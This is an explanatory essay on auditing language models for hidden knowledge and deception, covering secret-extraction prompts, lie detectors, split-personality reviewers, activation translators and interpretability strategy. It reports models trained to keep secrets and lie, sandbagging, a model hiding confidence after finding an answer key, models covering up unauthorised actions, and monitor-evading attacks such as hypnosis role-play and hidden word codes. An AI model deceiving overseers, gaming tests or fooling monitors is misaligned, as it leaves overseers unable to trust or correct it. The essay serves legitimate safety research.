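The most effective tools used only the text going into and out of the model. In one, the auditor asked for the secret and started the model's reply with "My secret is:", so that the model only had to continue the sentence. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had suggested that a model might learn secrecy only for its role as an assistant and reveal the secret when writing as the user. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the side constraint and the user's gender. No method worked well on the Taboo model when the auditor asked about the word directly, because training had strongly suppressed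 that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

The tools that read activations also helped, though less. One, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to a middle layer's activations to show which words those activations make most likely. In ordinary conversations, such tools significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools gave no benefit on the original model, which had no secret, except in the Base64 setting, where that model could already decode some of the instructions. The tools were therefore mostly detecting something the secret-keeping model had learned.

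Methods that read activations did worse when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. Any reporter that reads activations therefore has to read them while the model is using the knowledge.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that a planted secret can be unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to the secret. The activations were biased towards the secret even in unrelated conversations, which made the internal tools look very effective. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

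The simplest method's success is encouraging for current audits, but it is weaker evidence about how audits would fare against a capable deceptive model. Each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues expected that secrets that arise more naturally might be harder to extract.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Another simple method is to ask a model about its own answer. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, compared honesty training and lie detection in five settings. General honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking the models to classify their own statements detected lies with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, so even models trained to lie could often identify their lies afterwards.

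In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could improve on this. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example while the model played a company's press officer. They counted a contradiction as a possible lie, and another AI model reviewed the labels.

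Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to detect lies in their own conversations raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also worked on another, but detectors trained on other lies almost always missed deliberate underperformance. The detectors seemed to learn the surface features of each kind of lie.

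Simply asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. However, models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. An outside reader could answer the first question from the transcript alone, so these high scores are weak evidence that the models were reporting hidden knowledge.

Hopkins and colleagues suggested that a model may sometimes be unable to report why it gave an answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model to choose whichever option had a star beside it. It then chose a wrong starred option and defended the choice without mentioning the star. The computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's influence. The star could still be latent knowledge in ARC's terms, because the model used it to choose its answer. A method that relies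 on the model examining itself would miss this knowledge, but a tool that reads the earlier activations might detect it.

It is also hard to establish that a model is lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, have changed its belief, or just have learned a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving showed in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results from lie detectors difficult to interpret. They built 13 models that reason in text before answering, and used that reasoning to verify the models' hidden beliefs.

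Smith and Chughtai (2025) pointed out that many such problems affect follow-up questions as much as tools that read activations. Researchers need confirmed examples of deception to find out whether an interpretability tool works, even if, as people often argue, a capable schemer's behaviour would look completely honest and only interpretability could detect it.

### A second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used an open copy of the auditing game model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They added a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, which a developer can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, then comes on while the model writes a private review of its answer, ending in "pass" or "fail". Because the adapter is off during the answer, training it to be honest cannot change how the model behaves towards users.

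To make training data, another AI model wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause a particular fault. For instance, a model reviewing an essay might be told not to upset the student. The AI that reviewed the answers saw those from both versions and knew which instructions had produced each, so it had information that someone reading a single answer would lack. Dietz and colleagues wanted to avoid training the adapter to imitate an outside reviewer, which would make it what ARC calls a human simulator.

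They tested the method on equal numbers of answers that did and did not exploit the invented flaws.

| Reviewer | Flawed answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The secret-keeping model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The secret-keeping model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

None of the training examples involved the invented flaws, yet in many reviews the model named the flaw it had exploited, and sometimes the fictional study credited with discovering it. Even with no conversation to review, it could list some of its trained habits, such as asking German speakers for tips. An outside reviewer could not have learned this from the answers alone, so it is good evidence that the adapter exposed knowledge the model had been withholding.

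Ordinary Llama caught nearly half of the flawed answers without that knowledge, which means many of them contained visible clues. The adapter also wrongly marked 4.7% of clean answers as flawed. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of several review instructions.

In the standard version, the adapter is also on while the network rereads the answer, which slightly changes the activations. Another version switches the adapter on only for the review, leaving the original activations untouched. The researchers expected this to give a more faithful report, but overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. The activations were evidently more useful when the adapter could alter them to suit its task.

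On another model, Qwen3 14B, the method scored 90.6% on kinds of misbehaviour outside the training data, compared with 81.0% for a probe. The method was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggested that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to report.

The second personality can also fail under attack. An automated tester tried to make the model produce harmful content and then approve it. When the tester targeted the review itself, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, usually through a role-play involving hypnosis. Adding one sentence about the attack to the review instruction protected Qwen through 50 further attempts but didn't protect Gemma.

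### Translating activations into text

Other researchers have built separate translators for a model's activations. LatentQA, from 2024, trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in English. The training examples have known answers. For instance, the model under study might have a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and the translator is rewarded for correctly answering questions about that instruction. After enough examples, researchers can ask the translator questions whose answers nobody knows.

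Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two later versions. Activation oracles (December 2025) are language models that answer a wide range of questions about their own activations. Their developers tested them on tasks unlike those in their training, including finding misbehaviour introduced by fine-tuning. Introspection adapters (April 2026) train a model to describe behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They also work on models that learned their behaviours in very different ways.

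The translators that answer questions are reporters in ARC's sense, because they take a network's internal state and a question and return an answer. They are also trained much like the reporter in ARC's first proposal, on questions whose answers people know. Training could therefore produce a human simulator here too, meaning a translator that uses the activations to work out what the model was reading, then answers as an intelligent person would after reading the same text.

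Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which a translator revealed more than the model's answer did. Claude Mythos Preview came across an answer key during a test and gave the correct answer with low confidence. The translator interpreted the model's activations to mean that high confidence would look suspicious. This explanation fits the model's behaviour, but a suspicious person might also invent it. The blog also warns that translators tend to guess when they can't determine the answer, and may miss kinds of misbehaviour not covered in their training.

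### Honest or merely plausible

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided questions with known answers. They used two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation *h* into an English description *t*. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

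t = V(h)

ĥ = R(t)

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to *h*. A useless description should make the activation impossible to rebuild, so the reward should favor descriptions that contain real information about the activation.

ARC's counterexample to similar proposals in its 2022 contest, a reporter that hides messages in its choice of words, also applies here. For example, the two copies might come to use the word "rabbit" for something unrelated to rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. Both copies start out using English normally, which probably discourages a private code but doesn't rule one out.

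The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, for example revealing a user's occupation when the conversation gave enough clues. When a description suggested something important, such as that Claude believed it was being tested but hadn't said so, the researchers checked it with other interpretability tools or by changing the prompt. On an auditing benchmark, AI agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could sometimes succeed without the model's training data, which all the successful teams in the 2025 auditing game had.

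Such checks show that the descriptions are often useful, but are less able to distinguish what the model represents from what a reader would guess. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of tests involving destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations. This difference would be expected if Claude recognises tests, but a translator that only inferred the text and judged whether it looked like a test could produce the same pattern.

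Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much split personality training relies on a model's access to its own reasoning and how much on visible clues. They swapped the instructions attached to a small Gemma model's answers, so that an answer written under biased instructions appeared with neutral ones, and the reverse. The swap disrupted both the visible clues and the model's access to the reasoning behind its answer, and review accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. They then trained and tested Gemma on answers from Qwen. Gemma had done none of the reasoning behind those answers, so the swap could disrupt only the visible clues, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attributed the remaining 4.7 points to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning.

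The result suggests that the reporter was partly translating and partly imitating an outside reviewer. The figure is approximate because the subtraction assumes that visible clues affect both models' answers equally. Still, few other experiments are designed to measure how much a trained reporter translates and how much it imitates.

### How interpretability changed its aims

These methods became popular as leading interpretability researchers grew less hopeful about explaining models completely. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to give highly reliable evidence that a powerful model was safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of the network unexplained, so finding no deception is weak evidence that there is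 none. Nanda still thought the tools were worth having as one of several layers of defence.

That December, the team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for AI safety, and it would measure its progress by experiments on current models. A method that detects a real problem would therefore count as a success even if nobody could fully explain why it works.

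Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

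Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There is also more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

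These teams have aims close to those of the 2021 ELK report, which also sought useful answers without a complete explanation. But they want tools that work well enough on the next few models when combined with other safeguards, rather than a worst-case guarantee.

### The case for full understanding

Other researchers still want a complete explanation of how a model works. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people were reverse-engineering networks. ARC also wants a complete explanation, but not one that a person would need to read. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success.

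Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the Circuits articles and is now at Goodfire, makes the most optimistic recent case. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. That evidence was a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. If the neurons are already understandable, researchers can study the network directly.

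In the image network that the early work used, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of them were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in size or training data. Some neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started by detecting one thing and came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

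A neuron can have a positive or negative effect, and each direction is a "pole." Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, leaving only 2% to 4% unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* calls the work controversial.

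If Cammarata is right, this is good evidence against ARC's hard case, because a network made mostly of legible neurons has concepts that people can recognise. But knowing each neuron's job doesn't reveal what thousands of them do together, and a network with a million poles would have 20,000 to 40,000 that nobody could explain. A rarely used plan to deceive might depend on those poles, or on an unusual combination of ordinary neurons.

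*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but they required no labels and did better than searches for keywords or similar passages.

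### What the experimenters already knew

Experimenters could score the trials with planted secrets because they knew what each model was hiding. They also chose secrets that are easy to put into words, such as a gender, an instruction or a preference for mentioning populations. Even AuditBench, the set of 56 models that Anthropic released in 2026 to compare auditing methods, relies on implanted behaviours.

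The findings about test awareness are a partial exception, because nobody had to train Claude to suspect a test. But researchers have no known answer for whether Claude suspected one, so they can only compare one imperfect tool with another. Suspecting a test is also a familiar human idea, so these findings don't show whether a translator can handle concepts that people lack. Testing that would require a model that represents an event in unfamiliar terms and an independent way for experimenters to know that the event had happened.
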